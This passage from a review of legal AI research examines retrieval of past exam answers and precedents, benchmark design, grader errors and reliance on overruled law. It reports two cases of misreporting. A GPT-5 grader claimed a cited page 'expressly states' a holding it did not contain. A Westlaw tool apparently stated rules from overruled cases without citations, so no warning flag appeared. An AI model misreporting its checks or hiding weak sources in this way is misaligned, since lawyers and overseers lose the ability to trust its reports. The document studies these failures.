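When a new question q comes in, the system compares it with the old question, the supporting passage and the list of names. It can rank the cases by any one of these comparisons or by a weighted sum:

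score = 0.25 × sim(f(q), f(Q)) + 0.40 × sim(g(q), g(S)) + 0.35 × sim(g(q), g(E))

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The function f embeds text for comparing one question with another, and g embeds text for matching a question to other kinds of text. When g embeds the new question, it adds an instruction to search for relevant passages.

The weights make the system less likely to choose a past question only because its story is similar. Suppose one past question has similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on the three comparisons, and another has 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The first looks much more like the new question, but its weighted total is 0.64, while the second gets about 0.72 because its legal source fits better.

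Wiratunga and colleagues tested the method on 32 questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They embedded each answer and measured its cosine similarity to a reference answer. The average was 0.8967 without retrieval and 0.9141 with the best setup, which supplied three complete cases. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the answers became more correct.

An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject and wording. "The acceptance took effect when the farmer posted it" and "the acceptance took effect when the owner received it" would probably have very similar embeddings, although they lead to opposite results. A wrong answer can therefore closely resemble a correct one on the same subject, which may partly explain the high score without retrieval. Wiratunga and colleagues attribute that score to knowledge the model gained in training.

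The test is also circular. Mistral-7B wrote the questions and reference answers by combining pairs of stored cases that mention the same act, then answered the questions and produced the embeddings used to compare its answers with the reference answers. Putting those stored cases in the prompt could make its answers more similar to the reference answers without making them more legally accurate. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand and recommend evaluation by a legal expert as the next step.

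The past answers themselves made little difference. With one retrieved case, the supporting passage alone gave a similarity of 0.9121, and the complete case gave 0.9074. With three, the complete cases gave a slightly higher similarity than the passages alone, 0.9141 compared with 0.9092. Most of the gain therefore came from the supporting passage, which an ordinary RAG system would also supply.

*Elevating Legal LLM Responses* (2025) describes a later method that uses 16,190 criminal law questions from real people on the American website Justia. It gives the model the three questions most similar to the new one, with lawyers' replies. These replies average only 40 words, so they can state a conclusion but have little room for the reasoning behind it. American criminal law also varies by state, so a reply that was right in one state can be wrong in another on the same facts.

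### Retrieving past questions or training on them

Past exams can also serve as training data, so that the model learns from all of them in advance and doesn't need to search for a similar one. Shin's self-verification study, from January 2026, compared several ways of using the same past exams. Its training data contained only the questions and the official answers, whereas the later XLaw-JP-27B learned from a model's own worked answers.

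Shin tested GPT-4.1 on the 2024 multiple-choice paper, which has 175 points and a pass mark of 93. The past questions came from the 2019 to 2023 papers, and each score is an average of three runs.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 67.0 |
| Five past questions in the prompt | 68.3 |
| Five past questions, with self-verification | 76.3 |
| Training on past papers | 92.3 |
| Training on past papers, with self-verification | 94.7 |
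| Retrieval pipeline, one trained model in every role | 75.7 |
| Retrieval pipeline, a separately trained model for each role | 71.0 |

In self-verification, the model rereads the question and its own answer, and corrects the answer only if it is clearly wrong. The five past questions in the prompt, again fixed examples, added only 1.3 points, while training added 25.

The retrieval pipeline has four steps. One model selects past questions that seem relevant, and a second discards those that don't help. A third extracts general legal principles from the remaining questions and answers, and a fourth uses these principles to answer the new question. When the trained model filled all four roles, it scored about 17 points lower than when it answered the questions without the pipeline. About two thirds of the loss was in civil law.

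Shin attributes this to errors adding up at each step. The result is a warning about this pipeline, but it doesn't show that retrieving past questions is harmful, because the model that gives the final answer receives only the extracted principles, which may have lost an important condition. A fairer test, which Shin didn't run, would give the trained model the retrieved questions directly.

The trained model answered the inheritance question correctly on its own, but both versions of the pipeline got it wrong. Shin doesn't report which past questions the pipeline retrieved, so it is unclear whether a similar one caused the errors.

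Much of the gain from training may come from familiarity with the exam's format. Training raised GPT-4.1's score by more than a third, but its share of exactly correct answers rose only from 40% to 47%. Some of the extra points probably came from partial credit, which the exam gives for certain answers with a single mistake. Shin also trained a model on the separate true-or-false statements in *JBE-QA*. That model scored 64.0, lower than the untrained one, and answered a question containing three statements with four digits.

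Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, provide figures that make it possible to estimate how much of a gain comes from format. They trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on up to 1,514 American bar questions with explanations, and tested them on a separate set. Many of the untrained models' responses were so malformed that a program couldn't extract an answer. If those counted as wrong, the accuracy of the readable answers is roughly:

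accuracy of readable answers = overall accuracy / (1 − share of malformed answers)

Untrained Llama 3 averaged 35.8% accuracy, but 30.5% of its responses were malformed, so it got about 51.5% of its readable answers right. After training on 20 questions from each of seven subjects, its overall accuracy was 52.5% and fewer than 5% of its responses were malformed, so it got between 52.5% and 55.3% of its readable answers right. At most about 4 of the 17 points it gained therefore came from choosing better answers, and the rest came from giving answers in a usable form.

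Llama 2 did learn somewhat more. By the same estimate, its accuracy on readable answers rose from 32% to between 37% and 39% after training on about 225 questions per subject. Its untrained score of 18.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which is consistent with the assumption that malformed answers counted as wrong.

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 judged statements against statutes for the COLIEE task. Prompting the model, with or without examples, worked better than training it on past COLIEE questions. The survey also reports that training on relevant examples didn't seem to improve a GPT-3.5 model's results on the American bar exam. Training may help most when the exam requires an unusual answer format, as the Japanese bar exam does.

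### Turning solved examples into rules

The third step of Shin's pipeline is meant to turn solved questions into general rules. Lawyers did similar work by hand for *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025). The study doesn't use exam questions, but it shows how much a short statement of the rule can help compared with the full sources.

The task was to classify 891 clauses from employment contracts as valid, unfair or void. Two lawyers grouped the 112 void clauses by the reason they were void and wrote a guideline for each group. Wardas and Matthes call these "examination guidelines" because a lawyer would use them to examine a contract. Under one guideline, a clause in standard terms is void if it generally prohibits employees from assigning their claims to others. The 24 guidelines average 27 words, whereas the court rulings behind them average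 more than 3,700.

The models worked without any legal text, with full laws and rulings, or with all 24 guidelines. The full-text condition imitated a perfect search, since for each void clause the prompt contained the sources that made it void. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Legal text in the prompt | Share of void clauses found | Share of clauses called void that really were |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 42% |
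| Full laws and rulings | 37% | 73% |
| Guidelines | 80% | 67% |

Given the full texts of the right sources, GPT-4o was more often correct when it called a clause void, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the void clauses. With the guidelines, it missed a fifth. The three other models tested in all conditions also found more void clauses with guidelines than with full texts, by 16 to 33 percentage points, compared with 43 for GPT-4o.

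This comparison favours the guidelines because the lawyers wrote them from the same void clauses that the models then had to classify. Every void clause in the test therefore had a matching guideline, somewhat like an answer key. A new contract might contain a clause that is void for a reason the guidelines don't cover, and the models were instructed to call a clause void only if the supplied text justified it. Wardas and Matthes don't test the guidelines on new clauses. Their results still show that much of the difficulty was finding the rule in a long ruling, and that GPT-4o sometimes failed even when given the rule in one sentence.

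For past exam questions, this suggests storing a short rule, written or checked by a lawyer, next to each answer. The rule would need to include its conditions. For the inheritance question, it would need to say that a grandchild inherits in the place of a child "who has died". Without those words, the rule gives the wrong result when the child has renounced the inheritance.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

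Neither CBR-RAG nor the two Japanese studies measure how often a model copies the answer to a similar question when a changed fact should reverse it. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada didn't select examples by similarity, and Wiratunga and colleagues built their CBR-RAG test questions from stored cases that contain the material for the answer. The final score in Shin's pipeline would not distinguish copying from faulty extraction.

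The danger is probably real, since models also followed the used-car article in *Legal-DC* and the random articles on the Polish exam. Models could be even more likely to follow a past question than an irrelevant provision, because the question comes with a finished answer.

A direct test would use pairs like the two inheritance statements. The model would answer the same new question twice, once after seeing a similar question with the same answer and once after seeing one with the opposite answer. The difference measures copying:

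copying effect = accuracy after a matching answer − accuracy after an opposite answer

The effect would be zero for a model that always noticed the changed fact. A third run without any past question would show whether the examples helped overall.

Filtering for relevance would not solve the problem. Shin intended the second model in the pipeline to discard questions that are "superficially similar but legally irrelevant", but the statement about a child who has died is legally relevant to the one about a child who has renounced, because both concern when a grandchild can take the child's place. The contrast between them shows where the rule stops, so the retrieved question could help a model if the stored answer explained which fact decided it. An answer of only "right" or "wrong" gives the model nothing to check against the new facts.

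### Questions the model has already seen

Past exams are also widely available online, so a model may have learned them in training. This is called contamination when the questions later appear in a test. Zheng and colleagues point out that the official American bar questions in their benchmark are also in the public training set of MMLU, a widely used test of language models, and that developers may have trained models on them. If so, putting the same questions in the prompt may add no new information.

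Contamination can also hide the benefit of retrieval. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the test questions and gets them right with or without sources. On the remaining questions, retrieval raises its accuracy from a to b. The test then shows a gain of only:

measured gain = (1 − m) × (b − a)

If the model has memorised 40% of the questions, a real improvement of 10 points on new questions appears as 6 points. Nobody knows this percentage for most commercial models, because their developers don't publish the training data.

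The practice questions from Barbri give a partial check on memorisation. Zheng and colleagues believe no earlier dataset contained these questions, and kept them private. But a model's scores on the two sets could also differ because the Barbri questions are more modern in style.

Answers can also leak through the collection that a system searches, but this makes retrieval look better than it is. For a Barbri question, a successful search returns the answer key's explanation. Yet GPT-4o-mini missed more than a third of the bar questions even when given the gold passages. About 60% of the benchmark's bar questions come from Barbri, so if that share applies to both sets, the model probably got many questions wrong with the explanation in its prompt.

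Zubaer and colleagues kept their German cases and solutions private, and checked whether any model's essay shared unusually long runs of words with the official solution to its case. Because all German legal opinions share stock phrases and statutory wording, they also measured the overlap with the solutions to four other cases for comparison. They found no sign that a model had memorised a solution word for word, although this check could miss a solution that a model had learned in paraphrase.

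Their 81 cases also show that exam questions may have little in common. The cases cover 520 topics, 83% of which appear in only one case. The most frequent topic, the action for annulment (which asks a court to set aside an official decision), appears in 13. A system that searched these cases for help with a new one might often find a reusable account of the procedure, but would seldom find a solution to the particular legal problem.

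## Retrieved precedents and how models misapply them

Like a solved exam question, a precedent contains facts and an outcome, but it is also legal authority that lower courts may have to follow. Some subjects depend so heavily on precedents that statutes alone help little, as Shin's weak results in constitutional law suggest. Retrieval should at least reduce the number of false precedents, the largest problem in the Japanese essays, but a model may still misread a real one.

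### From a judgment to a rule

A statute states its rule in words the legislature chose. A judgment may run to dozens of pages, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that courts don't label the holding. The reader has to formulate the rule, and can do so narrowly or broadly. The holding of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, could cover makers of bottled drinks, makers of any product, or anyone whose carelessness might foreseeably injure someone else.

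The crudest mistake is to reverse a precedent's holding. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI tool did this with *Robers v. United States*, a case about how much a mortgage fraudster owed the lenders. The Supreme Court held that a bank that takes over the house has not yet recovered any of the loan, but the tool cited the case for the opposite rule.

Judges also describe arguments and laws that they then reject. In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, the defendant argued that a federal statute was unconstitutional. The appeals court disagreed, but Westlaw's tool reported that the court had found the statute unconstitutional. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down.

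A remark that a court didn't need for its decision can be as clear as a holding, so it is easy to mistake for one. A lawyer who in 1970 cited the California Supreme Court's remark about options as settled law would have overstated its authority, because the court made it a holding only in 1974, in the San Jose restaurant case.

The model also has to account for which courts can overrule which. One Westlaw answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

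Finally, the new facts must be like the old ones in the respects that matter. It is irrelevant that *Adams v Lindsell* was about wool and the farmer's problem is about land, but the $100 the farmer paid for the option, though a small detail, changes the result. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that nobody can find such details by counting similarities, because the reader first needs the principle that connects the two cases. Here, the principle is that the posting rule protects people who accept an offer that the other side could still withdraw.

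### Tests of holdings and analogies

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tests one of these skills separately. Models must identify the correct statement of a case's holding. GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.744. (F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, and macro F1 averages it over the possible answers.) To check whether models were remembering famous cases, Arvin replaced the names and citations with fictitious ones. The score fell only to 0.728, so recognising the names explains little of the result, although a model could still recognise the wording.

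*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of tasks that judges might delegate, includes a task closer to what happens after a search. The model receives the facts of a dispute, a list of retrieved cases and a proposed selection from that list, and judges whether the selection is right. This was the hardest of four tasks, with an average F1 of 0.534 across 13 models, compared with 0.699 for judging summaries of court decisions. Models did worst when the selection left out a relevant precedent, averaging 0.293, and evidently accepted many incomplete selections. A lawyer would have trouble noticing this error because every case in an incomplete selection can be real and relevant.

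These averages understate what the best models can do. Most of the 13 models were small, and the test limited each reply to 64 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written reasoning. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 0.835.

One Korean case shows how a model can get a judgment's result right and its reasoning wrong. The Supreme Court declared a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and rejected the lower court's reasoning. The Korean model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. Qwen3.5-9B accepted one that gave the correct result but left out the disagreement. A lawyer relying on the second summary might cite the lower court's rejected reasoning.

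Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested analogy by itself. They removed the problem of reading a judgment by presenting each case as a list of four factors, which are facts that favour one side. The cases were artificial and concerned trade secrets. A difference between a precedent and a new case counts as a distinction in either of two situations:

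1. The precedent has a factor that favoured its winner, and the new case lacks it.
2. The new case has a factor that favours the side that lost the precedent, and the precedent lacks it.

A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't play it down. Suppose the company that won the precedent had locked its formula in a safe. A second company had no safe, but all its staff signed secrecy agreements. The missing safe is a distinction, but the second company can play it down because the agreements also show that it tried to keep the secret.

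All the models Zhang and colleagues tested found every distinction in every test. The reasoning models correctly judged whether each side could emphasise or play down a particular distinction in 65% to 92% of tests, but correctly listed all the significant distinctions in only 11% to 34%.

The scoring explains part of this drop, since one mistake makes the whole list wrong, as in the Japanese exam questions with several statements. Qwen3-thinking got 78.7% of single distinctions right. If a pair of cases has four distinctions, that accuracy would give a perfect list 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5's accuracy of 92.1% would give a perfect list 72% of the time, but it did worse than Qwen on the lists, so its main difficulty was probably keeping track of the whole comparison. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

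### Copying the outcome of a similar case

The experiments with past exam answers didn't measure how often a model copies the outcome of a similar case, but *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. The models had to apply a written policy to refund, warranty and similar requests, and also saw three past cases nearly identical to the new request. The 65 requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some runs and denied in others.

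In one case, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but not minor inconveniences. The researchers showed DeepSeek records of three weaker complaints, including one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. When the records listed these complaints as unsuccessful, DeepSeek denied the guest's request in all six runs. When the researchers changed the recorded outcomes to approvals, it approved the request in all six.

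They then removed the outcomes and varied only the facts. DeepSeek approved the request every time when it appeared alongside weak complaints, and denied it every time when it appeared alongside strong ones, such as a rental with no running water, apparently because ten minutes of hot water seemed acceptable by comparison.

The table gives the average change in the approval rate, in percentage points:

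| Model | Recorded outcomes changed from denial to approval | Strong cases shown instead of weak ones, without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

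The larger Claude and GPT models mostly stopped copying outcomes, but the facts of the other cases still influenced every model. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced DeepSeek's copying effect only from 39 to 29 points.

Copying an outcome can be correct in law, because a court must follow a binding precedent with the same relevant facts. Here the policy was the only authority, so copying was a mistake whenever the recorded outcome conflicted with it. The effect of the facts is harder to defend in either setting. A win for a tenant with no heating doesn't imply that a tenant with poor heating should lose. This situation can easily arise in legal search, because splitting a judgment into passages may separate the facts from the outcome.

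### The Polish National Appeal Chamber exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Only legislation binds its members, so its earlier rulings are persuasive authority. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the Chamber's 2025 entrance exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The researchers didn't know the questions in advance, worked within the candidates' time limits and submitted the models' first answers.

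The first part of the exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, most with three options. The researchers compared closed-book answers with two kinds of retrieval. The simpler kind supplied ten statutory provisions, found by searching with either the question alone or the question and its answer options. The full pipeline reworded the question and also searched the Chamber's judgments, official summaries of case law and a commentary on the Public Procurement Law.

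| Model and questions | Closed-book | Statutes | Statutes, search with answer options | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, past exams | 77.9% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, past exams | 69.5% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 85.1% |
| Bielik, past exams | 65.9% | 68.3% | 67.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 exam | 72% | 78% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 exam | 64% | 62% | 54% | 40% |
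| Bielik, 2025 exam | 64% | 72% | 78% | 70% |

On 249 questions from past exams, the full pipeline raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points over its closed-book score. On the 2025 exam, the gain was 2 percentage points, or one question.

Part of the reason is that the researchers had used the past questions to build and choose the pipeline. Developers who test changes on a fixed set of questions keep the changes that raise the score, including some that help only on those questions. The resulting score is therefore higher than it would be on new questions. The full pipeline's 2025 scores don't have this problem, because the researchers chose the pipeline before they saw that year's exam.

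The size of this bias depends on how many versions the developers try and how much the scores vary by chance. The standard error of a score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 80% accuracy on 249 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points. Picking the highest score from four equally good methods would add about one standard error on average, so choosing among the four methods in the table can't explain the pipeline's whole lead. Repeatedly adjusting the prompts and the search could have added more. The exam committee also told the researchers that the 2025 questions differed in difficulty, and the average closed-book score was 4 points lower than on past exams.

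Chance matters much more with only 50 questions. The standard error of GPT-4.1's 74% is 6.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 86%. The statute search that used answer options led the pipeline by 10 points, or five questions. Even if it got everything right that the pipeline did, plus five more, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6% of the time. The lead is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

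The 84% score also has a selection problem, because it is the best of four results on the same exam, and the researchers obtained it after the exam was over. Karp and colleagues point out that the score has little practical relevance, since a lawyer with a real question has no answer options to include in the search.

The committee noted that the questions depended mainly on statutes, and Karp and colleagues suggest that adding case law may have caused errors. This is plausible for 2025, but on the past questions all three models did best when judgments were included.

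Claude scored 40% mostly because it left 20 of the 50 questions unanswered. The pipeline calls the model many times per question, and Anthropic limits how quickly customers can make these calls, so Claude answered only 30 questions within the hour. It got 20 of those right, or 67%. There is little evidence for Karp and colleagues' conclusion that Claude has a problem with retrieval in Polish law. The full pipeline raised Claude's accuracy on past questions by 15.6 points, a larger gain than for either of the other models.

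Claude's drop to 54% with the statute search could also be partly due to the marking. A program took the first standalone "a", "b" or "c" in each reply as the answer. "A" is also a common Polish word for "and", so the program could have misread any reply that began with an explanation.

### Written judgments with access to precedents

In the second part of the exam, candidates write a judgment on an invented case. Human candidates had to rely on memory, while the models could search the Chamber's past rulings. The pipeline first listed each allegation and turned it into a general legal question for the search. The model then decided whether to uphold each allegation, and a final step combined these decisions into a judgment.

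The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. The committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions and found fundamental errors that would have disqualified each of them regardless of the score.

The case involved a company whose bid for a public contract included an incomplete document. According to the official solution, the buyer's specifications had led to the gap, so Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law required the buyer to ask for the missing material. Article 107(3) prevents bidders from adding some kinds of document later, but it didn't apply because this document didn't affect how the buyer scored the bids. The committee found that Claude misinterpreted Article 107(3) and that Bielik confused its ban with a different question about the bid. Both models cited a real provision on the right subject without determining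 whether its conditions were met.

GPT-4.1's judgment looked the most professional, but the committee found its precedents irrelevant or misapplied. It quoted rulings only loosely related to the case, drew wrong conclusions from them, and raised a legal issue that the facts didn't contain. This issue may have come from the retrieved rulings, but the researchers don't trace its source.

The models had little trouble reading the facts. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees with about 98% accuracy. The exam doesn't show whether the precedents helped or harmed, because no model wrote a judgment without them. It also covered only one case, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

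### Canadian answers based on the right cases

*CanLegalRAGBench*, first published in May 2026, tested models on many more precedents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the benchmark's 532 questions from the facts of real court decisions. Law students and a paralegal then searched for relevant cases and selected passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted answers from those passages, and the students and paralegal edited or approved them.

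Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded three smaller models' answers by splitting each answer into claims. "Accuracy" is the share of claims that the experts' answer supports, and "groundedness" is the share that the retrieved cases support.

| Model | Accuracy, experts' cases | Accuracy, own search | Groundedness, experts' cases | Groundedness, own search | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
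| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 11,550 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 49% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 6,057 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 58% | 42% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 14,685 |

Answers longer than the experts', which averaged about 3,900 characters, could lose accuracy by including true statements that the experts had left out. An accuracy of 58% therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the answers were right. The researchers checked 25 of Qwen's unmatched claims by hand and found that 20 were too detailed or irrelevant and only two were hallucinations.

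Some of these digressions are still failures of analogy. One answer discussed the factors that had decided other people's applications for employment insurance, although the question had already established that this person was ineligible. The reasoning came from real cases, but the person's ineligibility made it irrelevant.

The condition with the experts' cases is also an imperfect oracle. It used the right cases, but a search program still chose which passages the models received. A model could therefore miss a holding because the search had picked a different part of the judgment.

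The researchers also examined claims that the cases didn't appear to support, 25 from Gemma with the experts' cases and 25 from Gemini with its own search. These were among the real errors:

- **Misapplied tests.** An answer used the test for litigation privilege, which protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, to decide a question about solicitor-client privilege, which protects communications with a lawyer. A retrieved document discussed both.
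- **Misattributed documents.** An answer made a correct point about the context of tweets but cited a case that never mentions social media. Another retrieved case discussed the subject at length.
- **Overstated authority.** Some answers presented a court's reasoning about one set of facts as a general rule of law. One presented the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov*, a leading case on how courts review government decisions, as the majority's.
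- **Wrong jurisdiction.** An answer attributed a British Columbia decision to the courts of Yukon, apparently because the user lived there.

Small changes in wording also made rules weaker or stricter. One answer replaced "shall not" with "may not", and another turned a duty to do something on request into a duty to do it in every case.

### The estimate of 8% to 29%

*CanLegalRAGBench* estimates that between 8% and 29% of claims are hallucinations. The upper figure is the share of Qwen's claims that the grader found unsupported when Qwen used its own search. The lower figure allows for the grader's mistakes:

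hallucination rate = share of claims marked unsupported × share of those that are real errors

Multiplying the share of claims marked unsupported by the share of real errors in a sample of those claims gives an estimated error rate of about 9% for Gemini with its own search (23.4% × 40%) and about 12% for Gemma with the experts' cases (20.2% × 58%). Multiplying the lowest figure for each share gives 8%, but this combines figures from different models. The samples are also small. Ten real errors among 25 claims are compatible with a true share of about 23% to 59%, so Gemini's rate could be between 5% and 14%.

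The abstract of *CanLegalRAGBench* describes the same range as the share of claims that the retrieved documents don't support, but that share is a different quantity and ranged from 20% to 29%.

The rate of legal errors may exceed even 29%, because the researchers looked for hallucinations only among claims that the grader had rejected. If a model presents a losing party's argument as law, the grader may find the argument in the judgment and accept the claim.

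### Errors by automatic graders

Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a grader by asking it to mark the same three Polish judgments that the exam committee marked. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the official solution.

| Model | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
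| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o's scores were far too high and barely separated the best judgment from the worst, apparently because it could compare a judgment with the solution but not assess how much a difference mattered. When grading Bielik's judgment, it identified the reliance on Article 107(3) instead of Article 107(2), which was the central issue of the case, but called this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points.

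The committee knew that AI had written the judgments and may have given them lower marks for that reason, although its members said the work was so poor that knowing this made no difference. GPT-4o is also an old model, and three judgments on one case are too few to show how well current graders perform.

In *CanLegalRAGBench*, the grader was instead too strict. It wrongly rejected 15 of the 25 Gemini claims that the researchers checked, mostly because those claims introduced the topic or combined several cases in words that no single document used. Two other models graded the same claims, and their verdicts correlated with Gemini 2.5 Pro's at only 0.68 and 0.73. Since graders can be too lenient in one test and too strict in another, no standard correction applies to their scores.

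Newer graders can also report checks they haven't made. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave GPT-5 citations with altered page numbers and asked whether the cited page supported the point. In one example, the citation to a Supreme Court decision on age discrimination was off by three pages. GPT-5 approved it, saying that the page "expressly states" the holding, although the page did not. The model may have recalled the case from training instead of checking the text.

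*CanLegalRAGBench* calls for more reliable measures, and two of the researchers behind it, Taranukhin and Shwartz, proposed one in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. Their standard would require a source to have the legal status the answer gives it, so an answer that presented a minority opinion as the majority's would fail even if it quoted the opinion exactly. *CanLegalRAGBench* mostly ignores how much weight a court's decisions carry and how old they are.

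## Reliance on outdated law

A model can read a precedent correctly and still mislead its user if a later court has rejected that precedent. The third premise of the case for retrieval is that the sources a system finds are still good law. A source can lose this status in several ways while its old text stays in the database:

- A higher court reverses the decision on appeal, as happened to the trial court's ruling in *Doo v. Packwood*.
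- A court overrules an earlier case, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. Sometimes it rejects only one point and leaves the rest standing.
- A legislature replaces a court's rule. After the Supreme Court found the time limit for some whistleblowers' claims ambiguous, Congress amended the False Claims Act to clarify it. Lexis+ AI handled this one well, citing the updated section and correcting the question's outdated premise.
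- A legislature amends a provision, sometimes by changing only a few words.
- A legislature repeals a whole law.

Applying the newest law can also be a mistake, because courts often have to apply the law as it stood at the date of the facts. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German police officer who orders a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge is available to decide. The order was unlawful because police could then act alone only if waiting would endanger the investigation. Since 24 August 2017, police have been able to order such samples themselves in drink-driving cases, so a system that relies on today's code would wrongly classify the order as lawful.

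*NitiBench+* (November 2026), the successor to an earlier Thai benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, also by them, compares 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law in force on 1 September 2026. Half of the decisions cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed, and for the Supreme Court the share is 67%. The share that would mislead a reader is smaller, because many amendments change only the wording.

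### Why a search favours old authority

The text of a case does not change when a court overrules it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not place an "undue burden" on access to abortion before a fetus is viable. The court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and abortion laws now only have to pass rational basis review, a much more lenient test. A question about when the undue burden standard applies uses *Casey*'s own phrase. Thirty years of decisions repeat that phrase and apply it to similar facts, while decisions that apply the new test have less reason to mention it, so both keyword and embedding searches would tend to favour the older cases. Ranking much-cited cases higher would make this worse, because *Casey* keeps all its citations, including those from courts that reject it.

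The old and new versions of a statute can be nearly identical. Thailand's Bankruptcy Act once protected good-faith buyers of property from the effects of "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment named only one of those sections, and some buyers lost their protection. A retrieval system has almost no basis for ranking one version above the other unless it stores their dates.

When passages do show dates, models can instead favor newer ones. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages, and rerankers built on language models gave higher ranks to those that seemed newer. This preference would help in the *Casey* example but hurt in the blood sample example.

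### What citators catch and miss

Lawyers check precedents with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated each case. The two main American citators are LexisNexis's Shepard's and Westlaw's KeyCite, which mark cases with symbols. A red flag in KeyCite means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the user needs. A citator can miss a conflict if the later court never names the earlier case.

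Another weakness is that the symbol applies to the cited case and not to the cases it discusses. When Lexis+ AI gave the undue burden test as current law in the trial run by Magesh and colleagues, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That decision is still good law and appeared with a positive Shepard's symbol, but the answer relied on its description of *Casey*. The tool also presented a rule from *Arturo D.*, a California case about searching cars for a driver's documents, as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez*, the very decision that had overturned *Arturo D.*

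Ask Practical Law AI answered the abortion question incorrectly, stating that the undue burden standard applies to state regulations before viability. It cited three articles for employers, all of which discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*. One has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Better retrieval or a citator would not have prevented this error, because the model had current sources and misused them.

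A tool can also use a citator in a way that hides its reliance on overruled cases. Magesh and colleagues never saw Westlaw's AI tool cite a red-flagged case, but it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. They suspect that the tool writes its answer first, then adds citations and leaves out the flagged ones. One answer about the powers of courts of equity included an exception from a 2003 Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court rejected in 2004. The answer didn't cite the decision, so the reader saw no red flag.

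The researchers asked 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, for example by following or overruling it, and took the correct answers from Shepard's, LexisNexis's citator. Although LexisNexis also makes Lexis+ AI, the tool answered only eight accurately and hallucinated on another eight. On 11 questions about recent changes in the law, Lexis+ AI hallucinated three times, Westlaw's tool six times and closed-book GPT-4 nine times. The samples are small and the results date from 2024, but they suggest that retrieval reduced this kind of error without eliminating it.

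### Whether models recognise an overruled precedent

If a database has no citator, a model could try to work out from the decisions themselves which cases are no longer good law. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, suggests that models could help build lists of overruled cases by spotting sentences that overrule earlier decisions. This is easy when the model only has to judge single sentences, and according to *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), models do it very well after training on 2,000 labelled examples.

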